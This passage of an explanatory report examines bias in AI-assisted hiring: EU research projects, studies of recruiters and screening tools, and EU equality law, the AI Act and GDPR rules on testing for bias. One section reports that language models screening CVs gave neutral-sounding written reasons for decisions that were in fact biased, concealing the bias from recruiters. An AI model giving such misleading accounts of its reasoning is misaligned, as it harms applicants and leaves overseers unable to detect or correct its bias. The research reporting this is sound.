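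These lists don't transfer easily between countries. The original tests for racial bias use European American and African American first names, which reveal little about prejudice in Norway or Turkey. Grammar also causes problems. Another of the four tests has a model fill the gap in "___ is a programmer" and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she", after correcting for how often the model predicts each word anyway. In German, the word for programmer normally indicates the person's sex, so the model can choose the pronoun from the grammar alone. Puttick and colleagues therefore started with simple word pairs instead of full sentences. To find out which stereotypes to test for, the project drew on local literature, interviews and surveys, and held workshops with HR staff, NGOs and AI experts in the partner countries.

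A strong association in an embedding doesn't prove that a hiring tool discriminates. A program can link men with careers and still rank applicants fairly, or pass the test and still penalise career breaks. The gap-filling test also works only on models trained to fill gaps, which excludes most chatbots. According to CORDIS, the team began separate work on models that users can reach only through prompts.

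BIAS has published few results for a four-year project. The team planned to survey at least 4,000 workers in 31 countries and interview 365 people, according to CORDIS. Its progress report to April 2025 mentions the survey, and interviews and workplace observation in Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Türkiye, but contains no findings from them. The team also appears not to have published an evaluation of the Debiaser, so there is no evidence yet that it makes hiring fairer.

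In June 2026, four months before the BIAS project was due to end, its technology was still a proof of concept, according to Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026). That month the team planned to demonstrate a recruitment platform built on AI agents and introduce a free online course, according to Crowdhelix's *Tackling Bias in AI Recruitment* (2026).

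### What job seekers told FINDHR

FINDHR's partners held group sessions and surveys with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. WIDE+'s *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026) introduces the results. AlgorithmWatch reports that many participants felt powerless after sending numerous applications and getting only automated rejections, often outside working hours. They doubted that a person had ever read their applications. Some had changed their names to sound "more Western", retouched their photos to look older or younger, or played down their experience so that a program wouldn't reject them as overqualified.

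The project chose these people because they were at risk of discrimination, so their accounts can't show how common it is. A rejection that arrives at midnight shows that a computer sent the message, but a recruiter may have made the decision earlier. The accounts do show what applicants do when they believe a machine is judging them. Applicants who change their names also make bias harder to measure, because an auditor who infers ethnicity from names will misclassify them.

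### Monitoring bias without seeing anyone's ethnicity

FINDHR's researchers also developed methods for ranking applicants. One trains the ranking model on altered representations of applicants, designed to be fairer to people who belong to several minorities. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), this method doesn't need access to applicants' sensitive attributes.

A ranking program that is fair at launch can become biased when employers use it for new kinds of applicants or jobs. Asia Biega, a FINDHR researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, calls this emergent bias, according to WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025). To detect it, somebody has to keep comparing results between groups, but applicants may not want an employer to know their ethnicity or sexual orientation, and may feel unable to refuse when asked.

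He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-party Computation Protocols for Post-Market Fairness Monitoring in Algorithmic Hiring*, offer a solution that divides the information between two organisations:

1. After applying, the candidate goes to a web page run by an independent body, such as a research centre or a non-profit, which knows them only by a code.
2. The candidate can state their ethnicity or decline. If they decline, the program records −1, so the employer can't tell who answered.
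3. The program adds a random number to the answer. If the answer is group 2 and the random number is 57, the employer receives 59 and the independent body keeps −57. The program then deletes the original answer.
4. The two organisations run a joint calculation that adds the shares without showing the sum to either of them. It releases only results for whole groups, such as the share of women whom the employer invited to interview.

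The employer can't work out the group from 59 alone. But the independent body briefly handles the original answer before splitting it, so candidates have to trust that body to delete it.

The researchers tried the method on a European job platform with more than 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies. They used only age and gender, and the platform company itself acted as the independent body. The trial showed that the calculations work with real hiring data, but not that an outside organisation can run the system or that candidates would disclose their ethnicity to it. A data scientist needed about five months to build the system.

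In an example he and colleagues give from the resulting dashboard, women made up 39.39% of the candidates for one job, compared with 43.30% on the whole platform and 35.09% for similar job titles. The job therefore looks slightly unattractive to women compared with the whole platform, but fairly attractive compared with similar job titles. The team couldn't settle on thresholds that would be legally sound for every job, which limited the dashboard's use for automatic alerts.

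As with any test on small groups, chance can also distort the results, and the candidates who answer may differ from those who don't.

### FINDHR's recommendations

FINDHR summarised its advice in three toolkits, for policymakers, software developers and HR staff. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) summarises the one for policymakers. That toolkit recommends that the law define intersectional discrimination and require independent audits and monitoring of hiring tools throughout their use. Under its proposals, employers would have to disclose when and how they use such tools, and applicants could demand an explanation and a human review, and bring collective claims.

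Human review will help applicants only if reviewers are willing and able to overrule the tool. Recent studies disagree on how often they do.

### Recruiters and an algorithm in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters, an algorithm and the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a program has first recommended 100 candidates, whom the recruiters can check or skip. Between April 2023 and July 2025, they checked the recommendations for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for 21,695.

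The table shows women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 means parity. For the algorithm alone, Kaya and Bogers took the same number of top recommendations as the number of candidates the recruiters contacted.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
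| – from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose more women than the algorithm did, even when they picked from its list. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and algorithm together are fairer than either alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters decided when to check the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The algorithm's ratio was 0.71 for the jobs they checked, which implies roughly 0.68 for those they skipped. The checked jobs were therefore already somewhat more favourable to women before recruiters acted, which could explain much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. Kaya and Bogers give that difference as 0.063 in their text, but the figures in their table differ by only 0.041.

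The reason the recruiters chose more women is also unclear. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, although a CV can contain other clues. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned its preference from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photos.

They call their measure conditional demographic parity, but the figures above compare all the CVs online at the time, whatever the occupation. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, even an unbiased recruiter would contact fewer women. The results for separate job categories are therefore better evidence about bias. Men had the advantage in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, but 1.39 for executives and board members.

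Jobindex found from candidates' replies that they were no less interested when recruiters contacted a more balanced group. It doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired.

### One supplier and 1,746 jobs

Many employers buy their screening software from the same supplier. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that passed through one supplier, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and a program compared their results with those of at least 50 people already in the role. It recommended applicants who played like the current employees.

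Across all applications, the program recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look more closely when a group's rate falls below 80% of the highest group's and chance is an unlikely explanation. The company as a whole passed this test. But Bommasani and colleagues also examined each job separately and found that 10.6% of the jobs with enough data failed it for Black applicants. Those jobs drew about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was about 15%.

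At pymetrics, the overall figures hid gaps in particular jobs. This is the reverse of the earlier example of an employer with office and technical jobs, where an overall gap disappeared within each occupation. The gaps at pymetrics existed even though the company had tried to remove bias from every model and the games contained no names or CVs.

When employers use the same supplier, the same person can also be rejected repeatedly, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each decision had been an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been below 0.02%. Some of the excess is expected, since a weak candidate would also do badly with employers that decided independently. But Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier study of 83,000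 applications to large American companies.

The data predate the time when language models became common in recruitment, and about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. But the study covers real decisions at 156 employers, which few experiments can match.

### Language models and changed names

Experiments on hiring bias in language models usually change only the name on a CV, so any difference in the answer must come from the race or sex the name suggests. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removes most of the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether such an instruction still works under more realistic conditions. They used real CVs from the IT sector, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and always warned the models against discrimination.

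With a short, plain prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias.

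Removing names from CVs isn't enough to prevent bias either. The bias came back when Karvonen and Marks edited anonymous CVs to include membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown.

Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a CV, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for, say, texts about White and Black people, and found the direction u in which they differ. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

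v′ = v + (b − v·u) u

Everything else in v stays the same. The gap fell to under 1% in most tests and stayed below 2.5% in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, by anywhere from less than 0.5% to 3.7% depending on the model. An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can access, which rules out services such as GPT-4o.

Other experiments have found smaller biases or biases in the opposite direction. According to Karvonen and Marks, An and colleagues found race and gender biases of only 1–2% in a large study published in 2025. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes another study, in which models favoured men's names even for HR jobs, which women mostly hold. The bias grew by 22.2% when the CV contained little more than a name and a job title. A model relies more on the name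 when it has less evidence about the person, so school-leavers and others with short CVs are more exposed to this bias.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the systems learned. Jobindex's algorithm learned from candidates' responses to human recruiters, and pymetrics's programs learned from current employees, so both could reproduce an existing imbalance. Developers train chatbots not to discriminate against women and minorities, and that training may lead them to favour those groups in unfamiliar situations. This explanation would fit the results of Karvonen and Marks, but they didn't test it.

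The studies also measure different things. Changing a name shows how a model reacts to that name on an otherwise identical CV. Real men and women have different careers on average, so a model could score women's names slightly higher and still reject more women because it penalises part-time work. To detect this, an employer would need to run both kinds of test with its own prompts and job descriptions, and repeat them whenever it changed models. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

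### Whether people correct the machine

In a separate experiment, 528 people screened CVs in 1,526 scenarios, some of which included racially biased AI recommendations. Participants followed the biased recommendations about 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic. The Danish recruiters, by contrast, chose a more balanced group than the algorithm had offered.

Differences between the two settings could explain this. Jobindex's recruiters do this work every day and are responsible for the final list. They can also search the whole database themselves, while a recruiter who sees only the candidates a program has passed can't reconsider anyone it rejected. Jobindex's recruiters contact about 23 people per job, which leaves more room for balance than choosing between a few finalists.

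Better software may even make people less careful, an effect Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers cite his 2022 study, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

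## What EU law requires on bias in AI

Suppose an employer buys a program like the one at Adecco, which ranks job applicants and gives lower scores to those who live far from the workplace. Two bodies of EU law apply. Equality law forbids the employer to discriminate, whatever tool it uses, and a rejected applicant can sue. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires the companies that make and use such programs to look for bias in advance, but most of its duties on hiring tools won't apply until December 2027.

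### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law rests mainly on four directives, which member states must write into their own law. At work, the directives protect six characteristics: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In access to goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A bank whose credit model rejects older people doesn't breach the directives, though it may breach national law.

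Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic, as Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) explain in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*. One example would be a program that subtracts points for being a woman, which an employer could hardly ever justify. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. A hiring rule based on how far away applicants live doesn't mention ethnicity, but it could have this effect in a city where ethnic minorities mostly live on the outskirts.

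The employer can defend such a rule by proving that it serves a legitimate aim, that it is suited to that aim and that no less harmful means would achieve it. If the employer wants people who arrive on time for early shifts, the aim is legitimate. But the defence would probably fail, because distance is a crude guide to punctuality and the employer could ask applicants whether they can be there at six.

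The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reasoned similarly in *Kalliri* (2017). Greece required police recruits of both sexes to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court pointed out that Greece could test recruits' physical ability instead.

The directives set no numerical threshold like the 80% rule of American regulators. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court didn't think this gap was considerable on its face, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

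An applicant's main difficulty is getting such figures, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how a program scored the others. An applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But in *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or on what criteria. An employer's refusal to disclose anything can still count against it.

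### How the fairness measures fit the law

The legal test has two steps. A court first compares how a rule affects the protected group and other people, which is close to checking demographic parity. It then considers whether the employer can justify the difference. A legitimate factor such as occupation may matter at this second step, as in conditional demographic parity. A gap in selection rates is therefore evidence of discrimination but doesn't prove a breach.

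Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They consider it the measure closest to how the Court of Justice weighs statistics. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, among people who are alike in a legitimate factor, such as the job they applied for. In the earlier example of an employer with an office job and a technical job, women made up 59% of those rejected and 30% of those accepted overall. Within each job, women made up the same share of both groups, 80% for the office job and 20% for the technical one, so the conditional disparity was zero.

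But the measure can't determine which factor is legitimate. A judge has to decide that, as well as whom to compare, how large a gap matters and whether the employer had an alternative. Wachter and her co-authors accept this and offer their measure as evidence for a court rather than as a threshold for deciding whether a system is lawful.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues applied one mitigation method to three standard datasets and got different results on each. They conclude that whether an AI-assisted decision is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. A software company therefore can't certify its product as non-discriminatory for every employer, because a rule that is necessary for one job may be pointless for another.

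Equality law also restricts how bias can be mitigated. A lower cut-off score for women is direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action, meaning a measure to help a disadvantaged group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a priority rule that left room to consider each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates. A quota like the one in the earlier hiring example, which gave 15 places to unqualified women, would almost certainly be unlawful. Removing the distance rule is legally much safer because the same criteria would still apply to everyone.

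### Poverty and combined characteristics

Socio-economic status is not a protected characteristic in the directives. If the distance rule harms poor applicants of every ethnicity equally, they have no claim under EU equality law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists property and social origin. However, Roy and Papadopoulos note that the Charter applies to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, which limits its use against a private employer. They cite a 2019 comparison in which ten of the 27 member states protected some form of socio-economic status, such as "economic vulnerability" in France. The same program could therefore be lawful in some member states but not others.

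Protection is also weak against discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his pension scheme to pay his male partner a pension after his death. The scheme did this only for couples who had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60, and Irish law didn't recognise same-sex partnerships until Parris was past that age. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds together could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone.

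This reasoning would be a serious obstacle for a rejected minority man in the earlier intersectional example, because he could not show a gap by sex alone or ethnicity alone.

The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. But the directive concerns pay, so it doesn't help job applicants screened out by software. It also doesn't require employers to collect data on any ground other than sex. FINDHR has called for a legal definition that covers hiring tools, but the EU has not adopted one.

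### The AI Act's duties

Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems, meaning those used for purposes the Act lists as needing special safeguards. The list includes programs that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can be exempt if it only performs a minor task, such as sorting files by date, but not if it profiles people. Scoring applicants on their personal details is profiling, so a program that ranks them this way is high-risk. The company that develops it and puts it on the market is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

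Article 10 contains the main duty on bias. It requires the provider to examine its training and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must also represent the people on whom employers will use the program.

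Article 10 mentions discrimination but doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or an acceptable gap. It also concerns data, whereas the distance rule is a design choice, so a provider that examined only its CVs could miss the rule. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include discrimination even though the article doesn't mention it.

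Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if a program ranks women low, recruiters see and contact fewer of them, and a program that learns from those contacts will rank women lower still. The article refers to "biased outputs" without naming discrimination. Article 10 addresses much the same problem for programs that the provider retrains and releases again, because it mentions outputs that influence later inputs.

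Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could occur and what they will do if it does. This duty, too, covers discrimination only by implication. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A public hospital that uses the ranking program to hire nurses must carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to, even if it uses the same program on more people.

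Article 77 could help the applicant prove discrimination. It gives public authorities that enforce fundamental rights, expressly including the right to non-discrimination, access to documents that companies keep under the Act. In many countries these authorities include equality bodies, which support victims of discrimination. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, routes requests for these documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary and pass them on without undue delay. This adds a step, but equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

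Large providers that neglect their duties under the AI Act risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected job applicant receives none of this money and has to claim compensation under equality law. The employer can lose that case even if the provider has fully complied with the Act.

### Collecting ethnicity to test for ethnic bias

Finding out whether the distance rule harms ethnic minorities requires knowing, or at least estimating, some applicants' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of special-category data unless an exception applies. Four of the six characteristics the directives protect at work fall into this category: ethnic origin, religion or belief, sexual orientation, and disability, which counts as health data. A company can test for bias by the other two, sex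 and age, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, so the company that sold the ranking program could rely on it but the employer could not. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

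Under either version, a company may use the data only where this is "strictly necessary". It has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record its reasons. AEQUITAS found that synthetic data added little when a minority was very small, which could help a company show this.

The necessity requirement should also limit how much data a company collects. If a program selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, a test needs data on about 390 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An employer with 50,000 applicants would struggle to justify recording everyone's ethnicity to run this test, although tests on intersectional groups need more people.

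The company must also protect the data:

- it has to use strong security, including replacing names with codes, and technical limits on re-use;
- only authorised people may have access, and the company must document it;
- no other party may receive or access the data;
- the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The last two conditions make continuous monitoring difficult. In FINDHR's method, an independent body briefly handles each applicant's answer. On a strict reading, that body could count as a forbidden "other party", and the employer would then need another legal basis, such as the applicant's explicit consent. An employer that deletes its data after fixing the distance rule has to collect new data to check whether bias has returned.

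The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave their view on the extension in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported it but feared abuse, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. A summary on Mondaq reports that they wanted the law to define the permitted cases clearly and to require a sufficiently serious risk of harm from bias. Their caution is reasonable, since an employer that holds a list of applicants' religions could use it to discriminate.

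In the amendment's preamble, the lawmakers reply that bias can come from the deployer's actions as well as the provider's, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also do harm, for example by wrongly denying people a public permit. The European Parliament and Council kept the words "strictly necessary" and applied the same safeguards to everyone, but they didn't clearly adopt the authorities' test of seriousness. For the newly covered companies, a possible bias need only be likely to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights", a condition that most bias in hiring would meet.

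Article 4a allows these companies to test for bias but doesn't require it. An employer that tests for ethnic bias may create evidence that a rejected applicant can later use in court. The provider's duty under Article 10 therefore matters because it doesn't depend on the employer's willingness to test.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The table shows the new dates.

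| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Permission to use special-category data under Article 4a |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for how companies can comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. The lawmakers argued that without these standards and authorities, compliance would cost much more than expected.

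Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from a business perspective. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because they only delay the requirements. For job applicants, the delay itself is the problem. For another 16 months, providers have no duty under the AI Act to check hiring tools for bias, and equality bodies can't obtain compliance documents that companies don't yet have to write.

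An exemption for existing systems could prolong this. If a provider lawfully sells even one copy of the ranking program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new duties. It loses the exemption only when it significantly changes the design. Hiring software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change. Providers have a reason to argue that it doesn't, and to release products before the deadline. Equality law applies to these programs throughout.

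### The unfinished standard on bias

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By late October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

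The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, gives November 2026 as the date of the current version. To save time, CEN and CENELEC can now skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation on the draft ends in a positive vote, and leave any comments for the next edition (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the bias standard takes this route, an objection that an equality body raises now might be addressed only after companies have begun to rely on the first edition.

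According to DIN, the draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and algorithms. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. This wording fits equality law badly, because an employer can discriminate indirectly through a rule it specified itself, such as the distance rule, and might not regard the effect as unwanted. But the scope also refers to the AI Act, whose Article 10 covers prohibited discrimination whatever the company wants, so the final requirements may close this gap.

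In 2026, the BIAS project joined a panel on standards for fair AI recruitment at CPDP, a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection. According to Leiden University, the speakers argued that bias also comes from workplace culture, past inequality and assumptions about what makes a candidate suitable. They wanted social scientists, worker representatives, equality bodies and affected communities to help write the standards. The article *Standardised bias?* also questions whether standards bodies can settle such matters and have the legitimacy to decide on fundamental rights.

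For the ranking program, a standard could specify which groups the provider must test, how many people a test needs and what the provider must tell employers about the results. But it can't determine in advance whether a particular employer needs the distance rule. The courts still have to decide that.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are made. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the standards' development more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
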